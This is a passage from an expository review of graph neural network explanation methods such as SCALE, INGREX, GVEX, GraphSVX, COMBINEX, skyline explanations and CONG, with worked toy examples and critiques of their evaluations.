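The second formula is one round of message passing in the student. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $M$ holds the mask values, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, so an edge with a low mask value passes on little of its message. The edges with the highest values form the explanation.

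PGExplainer also computes its mask from pairs of embeddings, but it runs the masked graph through the original GNN, whereas SCALE runs it through the student, which has its own weights $W$. SCALE's mask therefore shows which edges the student's predictions depend on.

For node predictions, the student learns a weight for each link, and the weights around a node sum to 1. SCALE then ranks the neighbours with a random walk with restart, an algorithm familiar from search engines and recommender systems. A walker starts at the node in question. At each step it follows a link with probability $d$, choosing links according to their weights, or else jumps back to the start:

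$$r_{t+1}=(1-d)\,r_0+d\,\hat A_c\,r_t$$

The vector $r_t$ gives the probability that the walker is at each node after $t$ steps, and $r_0$ puts all the probability on the starting node. $\hat A_c$ is the transposed matrix of link weights. After enough steps $r_t$ stops changing, and the nodes with the highest values become the explanation.

If the student has learned the toy network's equal weights and $d=0.55$, the setting that Bui and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the walk settles at 0.64 for paper T in the toy graph and 0.12 for each of A, B and C. T scores far higher even though its own words count against its class, because the walk measures how much weight a node has in the averaging, not whether the node pushed the prediction up or down. The scores would also be the same if A held all the weight for "neural" and B and C held none, as long as the link weights stayed equal.

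The value of $d$ also determines how far an explanation reaches. The chance of taking three steps without a restart is about 17% when $d$ is 0.55 and 73% when it is 0.9. Bui and colleagues chose 0.9 for Tree-Grid, a synthetic graph with planted grids that take long walks to cover. They could compare settings because they knew the correct explanations, which a user with real data does not.

SCALE scores features by applying DeepLIFT to the MLP student. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for the actual features with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the features. The GNN loses much of its accuracy when its own weights are applied to the features without the links, so Bui and colleagues rely on the GNN's guidance during training to make the MLP a better substitute.

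Example-based explanations appear in INGREX and in the later dissertation, but not in the original SCALE paper. Bui defines them as

$$E=\underset{g'\in T_I}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Similarity}(e_G,e_{g'})$$

where $e_G$ is the embedding of the graph in question and $T_I$ contains the training graphs from either the same class or a different one. INGREX finds the closest matches with Faiss, a library for fast similarity search. Bui leaves the search for a similarity measure that people can interpret to future work.

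### Accuracy and speed

Bui and colleagues tested the structural explanations on graphs for which the correct explanation is known. Precision is the share of marked edges that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of edges in the correct explanation that the method marked. The table gives precision, then recall, as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SCALE |
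|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 80.44 / 100 | 96.85 / 100 | 98.90 / 100 |
| BA-Community | 59.27 / 100 | 54.97 / 97.07 | 99.17 / 100 |
| Tree-Cycle | 73.92 / 87.34 | 99.25 / 99.57 | 99.45 / 100 |
| Tree-Grid | 75.18 / 53.79 | 91.05 / 87.81 | 97.11 / 91.00 |
| BA-2motifs | 26.46 / 94.18 | 95.58 / 100 | 96.25 / 100 |
| Mutag | 14.66 / 71.49 | 50.64 / 99.37 | 66.18 / 99.72 |

On Mutag, SCALE and PGExplainer found nearly all the correct bonds. About a third of the bonds SCALE marked were wrong, compared with half of PGExplainer's and six in seven of GNNExplainer's.

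SCALE's developers produced these results themselves, comparing it with GNNExplainer (2019) and PGExplainer (2020). They asked the developers of both for evaluation scripts, received no reply and wrote their own. The methods also chose the size of their explanations differently. For node predictions, SCALE added nodes until it reached the size of the planted pattern, which directly helps its precision. The thresholds for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were chosen using Youden's J, which is the share of correct edges found minus the share of other edges wrongly included. When correct edges are rare, a threshold can score well on this statistic and still include many wrong edges.

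SCALE was also much faster. It needed 6.7 seconds for the Mutag explanations, against 153 for PGExplainer and 630 for GNNExplainer. On BA-2motifs, the times were 1.5, 183 and 107 seconds respectively. Surprisingly, PGExplainer was slower than GNNExplainer there. Luo and colleagues had found it far faster, but they left out its training time. The new timings may include that training, in which case the comparison favours SCALE, whose students are trained beforehand.

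### The Amazon fraud analysis

To test the feature scores, Bui and colleagues used a graph of about 11,900 Amazon reviewers, with 351,200 links between people who had reviewed the same products. Each reviewer has 25 behavioural features. The most influential feature was the minimum number of unhelpful votes a reviewer had received. A high share of one-star ratings and negative feedback also raised the predicted probability of fraud, and fake reviews tended to have shorter summaries.

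No correct explanations are available for these data, so the team compared the scores with other researchers' earlier finding that attackers usually give high ratings to the product they promote and low ratings to others. They conclude from the match that their method is "effective and accurate". However, the finding does not cover unhelpful votes, the most influential feature. More importantly, the MLP was trained mainly on the true fraud labels and could have learned how fraudsters behave without the GNN, so a match with known fraud patterns is weak evidence of which features the GNN used.

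### What INGREX combined

INGREX offers these methods through a web page. The user selects a node or a graph, and a server runs the relevant method and returns a result to explore. Bui and colleagues demonstrate the system in three scenarios.

The first explains node predictions on Cora. The user selects a paper on a map and sees the neighbours that the random walk ranks highest, with a share for each direct neighbour. For one correctly classified paper, three neighbours had shares of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26. For a misclassified paper, one neighbour had a share of 0.33 and five others had between 0.11 and 0.15. The team suggests that such errors occur when a paper lies near the boundary between classes and has links across it. The display shows the neighbours but not which of their words mattered.

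The second scenario covers features and uses the Amazon data. The web page contains a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code, in which users can apply their preferred feature-scoring method to the MLP student. They see a summary for all reviewers and the scores for a single one. This time the display shows no information about links.

Only the third scenario combines two kinds of explanation. For a molecule from Mutag, INGREX highlights the important bonds and shows two other molecules beside it, one from the same class and one from a different class, with their important bonds also highlighted. It does the same for BA-2motifs graphs. A user can check whether the highlighted group also appears in the molecule from the same class and is missing from the other. This is a better test than looking at the highlighted molecule alone, although two examples cannot establish a general rule.

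No scenario gives structural, feature and example-based explanations for the same prediction. Bui and colleagues leave combining the results of different methods in a single view to future work. The 2024 dissertation presents the same three scenarios, so the gap remained two years later.

### Explaining the students instead of the GNN

A joint view would have a more basic problem, because the structural explanation and the feature scores describe two different student models, not the GNN itself.

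In the toy graph, an MLP student can agree with the GNN on every paper and still have the reasons backwards. The GNN puts T in "Neural Networks" and A, B and C, which score −0.5 each, in "Theory". Suppose the student has to reproduce these classes from each paper's own words. T contains only "proof" and the others contain only "neural", so the student can get all four right by learning that "proof" indicates "Neural Networks" and "neural" indicates "Theory". With an all-zero paper as the reference, DeepLIFT then attributes T's class entirely to "proof", although in the GNN "neural" counted for that class and "proof" counted against it.

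With more training papers, the MLP would probably learn that "proof" indicates "Theory". But then it would put T in "Theory", and its feature scores would explain a different prediction from the GNN's. Either way, the scores can't show how T's neighbours influenced the prediction, because the MLP never receives their words.

Bui and colleagues answer part of this objection by saying that the students are about as accurate as the GNN. But two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, and the team doesn't report how often its students and the GNN agree. One of its experiments also shows that a student can predict well and still give poor explanations, as the structural student did on graph classification with $\lambda$ at 1 or below.

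The accuracy of the structural explanations is open to a similar doubt. One baseline, GCN-MLP, is a GNN with trainable edge weights that explains its own predictions. Combined with the random walk, it reached a precision of 98.87% on BA-Shapes and 99.36% on Tree-Cycle, almost the same as SCALE, and both had 100% recall. The difference was larger on BA-Community, at 85.75% against 99.17%. A network can therefore find the planted pattern almost perfectly without copying another GNN, so SCALE's explanations could score highly even if they did not describe its teacher. Fidelity tests on the original GNN would be more informative, but Bui and colleagues report only precision and recall.

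SCALE does not cover interactions between features and structure, as its paper acknowledges, so it cannot test even the simple hypothesis that T's class comes from the words in neighbouring papers. The random walk can show that A, B and C have weight, but not which of their words mattered. The MLP scores only T's own words, so viewing the two results together does not identify which words in A, B and C mattered.

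### A choice of explainers, and subgraphs with patterns

gInterpreter avoids students for most of its explanations. Mobaraki and Khan (2023), in *A Demonstration of Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, rebuilt 15 explainers in one environment, along with seven GNNs. The user picks a task, a test graph, a GNN and one explainer. Most of the explainers work directly on the chosen GNN, though a few fit a simpler model to it.

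The user can also test an explanation directly by editing the test graph and seeing whether the prediction changes. For a molecule, gInterpreter can show contrasting examples that its developers call isomers, which are graphs with a similar structure but different atom or bond attributes and a different class. GNNExplainer, one of the 15 methods, scores both edges and features, so gInterpreter comes closer than INGREX to offering all three kinds of explanation for one prediction. However, gInterpreter selects the examples by their structure and class, not by their similarity in the GNN's embeddings.

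gInterpreter is mainly useful for comparing explainers under equal conditions. Mobaraki and Khan measured fidelity as the loss of accuracy after hiding the parts marked as important, so higher is better. On MUTAG, four of the five explainers they report had higher fidelity with a more accurate GNN. For example, the fidelity of LRP, which passes the prediction score back through the layers, rose from 0.004 with a GCN that was 71% accurate to 0.253 with another GNN that was 85% accurate. GNNExplainer's fidelity fell from 0.481 to 0.361, although it was still the highest of the five. A user who compares explainers on only one GNN could therefore get a misleading impression of which explainer is better in general.

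*User-friendly, Interactive, and Configurable Explanations for Graph Neural Networks with Graph Views* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GVEX, which combines explanations of single predictions with a summary for a whole class. GVEX first searches each graph for a subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary for the graph's label. It tests both conditions directly on the original GNN, which SCALE does not do. In the molecule with two interchangeable NO₂ groups, GVEX would have to include both groups. If the user limited explanations to three atoms, no subgraph could meet both conditions.

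Among the subgraphs that pass, GVEX prefers those with a high value of

$$\frac{I(V_s)+\gamma D(V_s)}{|V|}$$

where $V_s$ is the set of selected nodes and $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the whole graph. $I$ measures how strongly the features of the selected nodes influence other nodes through message passing, $D$ rewards diversity in what they reach, and $\gamma$ balances the two.

GVEX then summarises the subgraphs by recurring patterns. It picks small patterns one at a time, favouring those that cover many nodes and miss few edges, until every node in every subgraph belongs to at least one pattern. One pattern for mutagenic molecules is the NO₂ group, and one for the other class is NH₂. Users can search for patterns, such as those that occur only in mutagenic molecules, and can ask for explanations of one class or both.

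This helps show whether a group highlighted in one molecule matters generally or only there, which the highlighted subgraph alone cannot show. Both levels still explain structure, and GVEX does not score features separately or retrieve similar cases. A side panel runs other explainers on a randomly chosen graph for comparison, but users have to reconcile the results themselves.

### "GNN Explainers 2.0" and newer tools

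In 2026 Khan and colleagues placed GVEX in a wider programme they call "GNN Explainers 2.0". They describe earlier explainers as giving one-off accounts of a model's final output, and want users to be able to ask follow-up questions, set constraints and inspect the model's layers.

One part of the programme deals with competing measures of quality. A large subgraph may have high fidelity but be hard to read, while a small one may leave out important nodes. Many explainers add these aims into one score, and Khan and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much weight each aim gets. Their alternative, called a skyline, removes an explanation only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose an explainer has four candidates:

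| Candidate | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Edges (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.08 | 8 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 |
| S | 0.35 | 0.12 | 6 |

R beats S on all three measures, so the skyline excludes S. The user can choose between P, Q and R. Khan and colleagues write that each explanation in a skyline is best on at least one measure, but Q belongs there as a compromise even though it is not best on any. All three are subgraphs, so the user gets several answers to the same kind of question, whereas INGREX is meant to answer several questions. A skyline can also become long, and the user then has to decide which measure matters most.

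The programme also has its own form of contrasting example, called "counterfactual evidence". For a node $v$, this is a real node with a very similar neighbourhood that the GNN labels differently. Khan and colleagues use such pairs to look for unfair treatment and prediction errors. Both nodes exist in the data, so the user does not have to judge whether an edited graph is realistic. However, the nodes may differ in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference led to the different labels.

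SliceGXQ, a tool from October 2026 described in *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), lets users ask about individual layers. It has a form for beginners and a query language for experts. A query names the nodes to explain, the layer, the maximum size of the explanation and any pattern it must contain. To explain layer $l$, the tool keeps the GNN's first $l$ layers and sends their embeddings straight to the final classifier. Users can then see what the network would predict after each round of message passing.

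Unlike SCALE's students, this shortened network keeps the GNN's own weights. But its classifier was trained on embeddings from the last layer and may work poorly on earlier ones. SliceGXQ therefore checks that the shortened and full networks behave consistently on the whole graph. It also checks that the subgraph is sufficient or necessary, depending on the request, and discards explanations that fail. Yu and colleagues have not measured how often explanations fail, so it is unclear how many requests would get no explanation.

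Yu and colleagues demonstrate the tool on YelpChi, a graph used for fraud detection, with a node that the GNN had misclassified. In the explanation, a nearby node appears as benign after the first and second layers and as fraudulent after the third. The user therefore retrains the third layer alone, and test accuracy rises from 74.2% to 83.9%. Yu and colleagues say that this example illustrates the workflow and does not show that the third layer was the cause. To show that, they would have to retrain the other layers for comparison.

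*GNN-VIEW* (2026) describes a viewer for GNNs that model the Earth's oceans and atmosphere. Two of its modes show the routes information can take through the graph, and a third measures how the trained model uses them. This distinction is useful because a missing link and an unused link can produce the same wrong forecast but need different repairs.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) presents G-XAI, a Python library that evaluates a set of explainers with one system and can turn their results into text. It also converts feature scores from a node's neighbourhood into a summary centred on that node. This summary is easier to read, but for paper T it could hide that "neural" comes entirely from the neighbours. The company that owns the library does not allow its release, so outside researchers cannot run it to check whether it does.

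## The case for a single explanation: joint objectives and models that explain themselves

INGREX and gInterpreter leave users to work out how different explanations of a prediction fit together. The argument for a single explanation is that this is the hardest part of explaining a GNN and that the explainer should do it.

The main argument is that links and features act together, so explaining them separately can miss the most useful answer. In the toy graph, paper T changes class if we delete two of its three links, or if we keep all three and raise its weight for "proof" from 3 to 4.8. It also changes class with a smaller combined change. Deleting one link lowers T's score to 0.333, and then raising "proof" to 3.1 lowers it to 0.3, which is enough to flip the class. An explainer limited to links would return two deletions, and one limited to words would return a large change to T's text.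 A user who saw both results would still not learn that deleting one link almost changes T's class.

Separate explanations can also contradict each other, as the explanations for T from SCALE's two students could. If one model produces all the scores under one objective, the scores at least measure the same thing.

GNNExplainer already learns its edge and feature masks in a single optimization, but their values aren't on a common scale. An edge with a value of 0.8 didn't necessarily matter more than a word with a value of 0.6.

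### Nodes and features on one scale

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) scores nodes and features in the same unit. It builds on the observation that most explainers follow the same three steps: they create a mask over nodes, edges or features, run the GNN on a graph altered by the mask, and turn the results into an explanation. In GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the main step is the first, where they train the mask. PGM-Explainer draws its masks at random, gives the hidden nodes average features, and fits a simple probabilistic model to the predictions. GraphLIME leaves the graph unaltered and relies on the last step. If explainers differ mainly in what they hide and how they hide it, one method can hide both nodes and features.

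GraphSVX does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the amount that they add to the team, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\big(val(S\cup\{j\})-val(S)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of players and $val(S)$ is the GNN's output when only the players in $S$ take part. To explain the prediction for a node, GraphSVX treats that node's features and all other nodes as players. It sets absent features to their average values in the data and removes the links of absent nodes. If a distant node takes part without the nodes in between, GraphSVX restores a shortest path to it and gives the nodes along the path average features. The scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

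The number of combinations doubles with every added player, so GraphSVX limits how many it considers. It ignores nodes too far away to affect the prediction and features close to their average. It also varies the features only while all other nodes are absent, and the nodes only while all features are present. With ten features and ten nodes, this separation reduces about a million combinations to 2,048. GraphSVX then samples from the remaining combinations and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients are the scores.

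We can work out the scores for T with and without this separation. If the four papers are the whole dataset, the average weights are 1.5 for "neural" and 0.75 for "proof".

| Player | All combinations | Features and nodes varied separately |
|---|---|---|
| "neural" in T | −0.78 | −1.50 |
| "proof" in T | −1.17 | −2.25 |
| A, B and C, each | +0.65 | +1.25 |

Both columns show that T's own text counted against its class and that its neighbours counted for it. ("Neural" is negative because T has less of it than the average paper.) But the shortcut nearly doubles every score, because it measures T's words when T has no neighbours and its own text determines the whole score, whereas with three neighbours T's text has a weight of only a quarter. Duval and Malliaros report that the shortcut gave identical explanations in their tests, and in the toy graph it preserves the ranking. However, it never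 combines some of the features with some of the nodes, so it can't detect the interactions that are the main reason for a joint explanation.

GraphSVX also doesn't show which words in A, B and C mattered. Duval and Malliaros left out the neighbours' words to avoid counting some of the influence twice. When the prediction concerns a whole graph, such as a molecule, GraphSVX scores either nodes or features, but not both.

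GraphSVX was more accurate than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on five of six datasets with known explanations. Duval and Malliaros also added meaningless features to Cora and to PubMed, another citation graph, increasing the number of features by 20%. They trained new networks and explained 50 predictions, and GraphSVX almost never ranked the meaningless features among the most important. This is good evidence that GraphSVX ignores irrelevant words, although the experiment didn't test whether it ranks the relevant ones correctly.

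### Who chooses the weights?

CF², a method that Tan and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary. Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, describe its objective as a weighted sum of the two aims, which it pursues by learning masks over edges and features. In outline, it maximises

$$\alpha\cdot\text{sufficiency}(S)+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{necessity}(S)$$

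For T, the links to A and B achieve both aims. If T has a fourth neighbour, D, the smallest subgraph that achieves both has three links, even though any two are enough to keep the class. A user who saw only the combined answer would not learn that two links are sufficient.

A weighted sum also faces Khan and colleagues' objection that the weights can determine the result. Suppose an explainer scores a subgraph by adding its necessity and sufficiency (Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−) and subtracting a fixed penalty for each edge. The table shows the scores of candidates P, Q and R from the earlier skyline example under three penalties, with the highest score in bold.

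| Candidate | Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− | Edges | Score at 0.03 per edge | Score at 0.035 | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 12 | **0.19** | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Q | 0.42 | 8 | 0.18 | **0.14** | 0.02 |
| R | 0.30 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.125 | **0.05** |

Each candidate explanation scores best under one of the penalty weights. Nothing about the GNN determines which weight is right, and a user who sees only the top-scoring explanation doesn't know that the others scored nearly as well.

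The same problem affects COMBINEX, a method that searches for the smallest joint change to links and features that flips a prediction. This is the kind of answer that separate explanations missed for T. Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CF}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_E+\alpha\,\mathcal L_X$$

The term $\mathcal L_{CF}$ pushes the prediction towards a different class and no longer applies once the predicted class has changed. $\mathcal L_E$ measures the change in the edges and $\mathcal L_X$ the change in the features. COMBINEX adjusts the edges and features by gradient descent, then rounds the edges and any features that must be whole numbers to obtain a valid graph. The weight $\alpha$ can stay constant or change during the search.

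On CiteSeer, a citation graph with 3,703 word features, COMBINEX flipped every prediction of a GCN, while CF-GNNExplainer, which can only delete links, flipped 10.8%. COMBINEX also took less time, 7.7 seconds compared with 45.6.

Giorgi and colleagues credit these results to the balance between feature and edge changes, but their figures suggest that the feature changes alone were responsible. The share of edges that COMBINEX changed on CiteSeer rounds to 0.000. A variant that could change only features also flipped every prediction. It altered 0.1% of the features, compared with 3.1% for the standard version, and its altered graphs stayed closer to the average of the data. Deleting edges at random flipped 12.3% of predictions, slightly more than CF-GNNExplainer did, so for most CiteSeer papers there may be no set of deletions that changes the class. The experiment gives a good reason to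 include features in a counterfactual, but it doesn't show that optimising edges and features together helps.

COMBINEX changed 3.1% of the features when $\alpha$ was constant and 31.3% when it decayed exponentially. Both versions flipped every prediction, so a user could get a list of feature changes ten times as long because of a setting unrelated to the GNN.

### Avoiding weights by searching for trade-offs

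In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) reject the weighted sum. They argue that the weight is hard to set, partly because the two quantities they want to maximise, which they call simulatability and counterfactual relevance, have different ranges for different nodes.

An explanation is simulatable if it is small and the GNN makes nearly the same prediction from it as from the full graph. If $y$ is the GNN's list of class probabilities for the full graph and $y'$ the list for a subgraph $G_i$, the measure is

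$$\nu(G_i)=-\big(\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y')+\mathrm{KL}(y'\,\|\,y)\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, so the best possible value of $\nu$ is zero. Counterfactual relevance measures how much worse the match becomes when part of the explanation, $\Delta$, is removed to leave $\tilde G_i$:

$$\mu(G_i,\tilde G_i)=\frac{\nu(G_i)-\nu(\tilde G_i)}{|\Delta|}$$

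If removing two nodes lowers $\nu$ from −0.05 to −1.05, $\mu$ is 0.5. Dividing by the size of $\Delta$ favours small removals with large effects.

The method lists all connected subgraphs around the node up to a set size (at most five nodes in the main experiments) and runs the GNN on each. It then ranks these subgraphs separately on each measure, using the absolute value of $\mu$, and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks. A subgraph ranked fourth on both measures, with a sum of 8, beats one ranked first and ninth, with a sum of 10. Liu and colleagues prove that the winner is always Pareto optimal, which is the condition for belonging to a skyline. But adding the ranks is also a choice of weights, because it gives the two measures equal importance.

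The method also excludes subgraphs that contain a cycle, to avoid circular explanations such as "Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is one because he cited Alice". This makes sense for citations, but it rules out the right answer when that answer is a structure with a cycle, such as a carbon ring or one of the houses in BA-Shapes.

Liu and colleagues tested whether people care about both measures by showing ten participants explanations of predictions for five Cora papers. For every paper, each participant saw one explanation with high simulatability and one with low simulatability, each with two possible causes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well the explanation reproduced the prediction, how important each cause seemed and whether they accepted the explanation. Acceptance was clearly higher when simulatability was high, and high counterfactual relevance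 then raised it further. Participants also found the causes with higher counterfactual relevance more convincing.

These results support the choice of measures only weakly. The participants saw charts of the predicted probabilities for the full graph and for the explanation, so they could judge simulatability by comparing the two, without understanding why the GNN made its prediction. They gave their opinion of each explanation but were never asked to guess what the model would predict. The 100 answers to each question also came from only ten people.

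The method had the best simulatability on all nine test graphs. It also beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on counterfactual relevance every time, but never came first on that measure. On a graph of computer science co-authors, a simple gradient method scored 0.568 for counterfactual relevance, compared with 0.263 for this method, but had by far the worst simulatability. No method was best on both measures for any graph, so whoever chooses the method for a single explanation also decides for the user which measure to prioritize.

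### Returning a set of explanations

Qiu and colleagues respond by returning several of the best trade-offs. Their method, skyline explanations, produces the skylines in "GNN Explainers 2.0". Their example is a Bitcoin account that a GNN has labelled "illicit". Criminals may launder money by sending small amounts through long chains of shadow addresses, or by repeatedly splitting small sums off a large one. A sufficient subgraph matches one of these patterns and a necessary subgraph matches the other. Qiu and colleagues write that in most cases the explanations from CF² captured at most one pattern. A skyline of three subgraphs showed each pattern and a combination of the two.

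The user sets a limit, $k$, on the number of subgraphs. Without one, a set of trade-offs can be very long, and Qiu and colleagues got about 200 subgraphs from the method of Liu and colleagues. (They seem to have counted all its Pareto-optimal candidates, since the original method picks one.) Within the limit, they look for the $k$ subgraphs that together beat the largest number of other candidates:

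$$DS=\Big|\bigcup_{S\in\mathcal G}\{S' : S \text{ dominates } S'\}\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of chosen subgraphs, and $S$ dominates $S'$ if it keeps $S'$ out of the skyline. Finding the best set is NP-hard even with three measures, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The algorithm starts with the part of the graph that can affect the prediction and removes edges from the outside inwards. It keeps candidates that are either sufficient or necessary. Once it has $k$ of them, it swaps in a new one only if this raises $DS$ by a factor of at least $1+1/k$. The final set's $DS$ is guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the best possible using the candidates the algorithm has checked.

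On Cora, with $k$ set to 10, the subgraphs averaged 1.34 times the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations and 2.81 times that of CF²'s. Qiu and colleagues calculated quality from Fidelity+, Fidelity− and size, the same three measures that their algorithm optimises, so it had an advantage over explainers designed for other objectives. In two further comparisons, they compared the best of up to ten subgraphs with the single subgraph that GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or CF² returns. The best of ten would tend to score higher than a single subgraph even if the ten were no better on average.

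A skyline also weakens the argument for a single explanation, since the user again has several subgraphs to compare. Because these subgraphs may overlap, Qiu and colleagues offer a version that rewards variety. It adds the share of nearby nodes that the subgraphs cover to a measure of how much they differ, so someone again has to choose how to weight the two.

### Models that predict from their explanations

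Even with a perfect joint objective, a post-hoc explainer would still describe a prediction that the GNN made without it. Some self-explaining models avoid this separation by classifying a case based on its similarity to other cases, so the examples the user sees are the ones that determined the prediction. INGREX instead retrieves its examples after the prediction.

SEGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced in 2021, classifies a node using the labels of the most similar labelled nodes. It measures similarity by comparing both the nodes' features and the structure around them. Bui objects that SEGNN is slow to train and that too little attention was given to how its explanations are presented. ProtGNN, from Zhang and colleagues in 2022, learns a small number of prototypes for each class during training and classifies a graph by how close its embedding is to each one. One version also marks the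 part of the graph that most resembles the prototype.

Bui's own model, CONG, stores parts of the training graphs and predicts from those. It calls these subgraphs "concepts". In a set of molecules, for example, one concept might be an NO₂ group. CONG computes node embeddings and uses them to select a subgraph $\tilde G$ from each training graph $G$, with the objective

$$\max_{\tilde G\subset G}\ I(\hat Y;\tilde G)-\lambda_1 I(G;\tilde G)+\lambda_2 I(\hat Y;G)$$

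Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $\hat Y$ is the predicted outcome. The first term favours subgraphs that reveal the outcome, and the second favours those that retain little else of the graph. Bui added the last term to keep the model from focusing too much on particular subgraphs. A further penalty steers CONG towards the smallest useful subgraph.

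To classify a new graph, CONG selects a subgraph from it and looks for the closest stored concepts. It compares subgraphs with an approximation based on the Earth Mover's Distance. Imagine the nodes of one subgraph as piles of earth and the nodes of the other as holes. The distance is the lowest total cost of filling the holes:

$$\min_{t\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}t_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the amount moved from node $i$ to node $j$, and the cost $d_{ij}$ is higher for nodes that are less alike. All the piles have to be used up and all the holes filled. The amounts also show which node matched which, so CONG can draw lines between an atom in the new molecule and its counterpart in the stored one.

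CONG scores each stored concept and adds up the scores for each class. Suppose the three closest concepts have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two come from mutagenic molecules and the third from a harmless one, CONG predicts "mutagenic", with a total of 0.8 against 0.2. The user can see the selected subgraph, the three examples and how much each example contributed, all of which come from the computation that produced the prediction.

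This is probably the best case for the single-explanation view, and it comes from the same researcher who developed SCALE and INGREX. CONG still shows the user both a subgraph and examples, so the two positions are closer here than they seem. Unlike in INGREX, one computation produces both, so they can't describe different models. In Bui's tests, all versions of CONG predicted more accurately than the models he compared it with, which counts against the common worry that self-explaining models are less accurate.

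CONG has its own limitations. It is a new model, so it can't explain a GNN that a bank or laboratory already uses. Someone has to choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in its objective. And because CONG compares embeddings, a match still doesn't show whether two nodes are alike in their features or in their links.

### When a model explains its own explanation differently

When a self-explaining model receives only the subgraph it selected as its explanation, it often selects a different subgraph. We might expect it to select the same one again if it really based its prediction on that subgraph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) examines this problem in four models (GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT) that give every edge a score between 0 and 1 and then predict from the graph with its edges weighted by these scores.

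Let $h$ be the part of the model that scores the edges. It produces a first mask from the graph and a second from the masked graph:

$$M^{(1)}=h(G),\qquad M^{(2)}=h\big(G\odot M^{(1)}\big)$$

Self-inconsistency is the difference between the two masks, measured, for example, as the average absolute change in edge scores. On BA-2motifs, where the important edges are known, the scores of those edges stayed almost the same in all four models. The changes were mainly in the scores of some unimportant edges.

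The direct cause is message passing. The model scores an edge from the embeddings of its two nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. Weakening the surrounding edges changes these messages, and therefore the score. Tai and colleagues suggest that only some edges are affected because training gives the others a stable signal for or against their importance. The affected edges lack this signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

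This part is a hypothesis, but an experiment with SMGNN supports it. Tai and colleagues varied the strength of the model's penalty for large explanations. With a weak penalty, the scores of important edges hardly changed when their surroundings did. As the penalty grew, these scores became more sensitive to such changes, and at the highest setting they were more sensitive than the scores of unimportant edges. Accuracy fell to 81%, from between 95% and 97% under weak penalties. When the penalty left the model too few edges, it apparently lost its stable signal even for those it needed.

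The proposed remedy, Self-Denoising, runs the model a second time and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.85 the first time and 0.35 the second, while an important one drops from 0.80 to 0.78. With $\eta=1$, their corrected scores are about 0.43 and 0.78, so the important edge now ranks higher.

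Tai and colleagues tried this with the four models on four datasets. It improved the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, in all 16 cases. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%, for GAT on BENZENE, a set of molecules. Self-Denoising added only 4% to 6% to the running time. Also averaging over five separately trained models improved the explanations further, but required about five times the original computation.

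Results on fidelity were mixed. After the correction, the share of GAT's predictions on Mutagenicity that changed when the model received only the explanation rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. The original share was low partly because the average edge score was 89%, so the explanation was nearly the whole graph. The average fell to 74% after the correction.

Self-Denoising also gives up some of the appeal of a self-explaining model. The original prediction used the original scores, so the corrected explanation no longer shows exactly what that prediction was based on. The model can instead predict again from the corrected scores, but its final classifier has not been trained on such input. Tai and colleagues found that predicting again usually changed accuracy little, and that training the classifier for ten more rounds improved it.

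Some inconsistency may be harmless. In the toy graph, no single link is necessary for T's class. If we keep only the links to A and B, both become necessary, because T changes class if it loses either. An accurate measure of necessity should therefore give a different result the second time. The more serious problem is that some edges score high the first time only because of their surroundings, and a user who sees the explanation once can't tell which ones.

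Tai and colleagues did not test SEGNN, ProtGNN or CONG. They note that versions of ProtGNN that explain single predictions work much like SMGNN, and CONG also selects its subgraphs using embeddings from the full graph, so both could have the same weakness. The consequences might be greater in CONG, because a different subgraph could match different stored concepts and so change the examples too.

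## When explainers disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two explainers often highlight different parts of the same graph. People who favour several explanations expect this because they believe the methods answer different questions, but people who favour a single explanation can reply that some of the methods are inaccurate. Users should keep explainers that disagree only because they answer different questions, and drop any that are inaccurate.

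Testing each explanation against its own aim can show whether explainers disagree because one is wrong or because their aims differ. Suppose one explainer looks for atoms that are sufficient for a molecule's predicted label, another looks for atoms that are necessary for it, and they mark different atoms. Both are right if the first set preserves the label on its own and removing the second set changes it. If the first set gets a different label on its own, the first explainer is wrong, whatever the second one returned.

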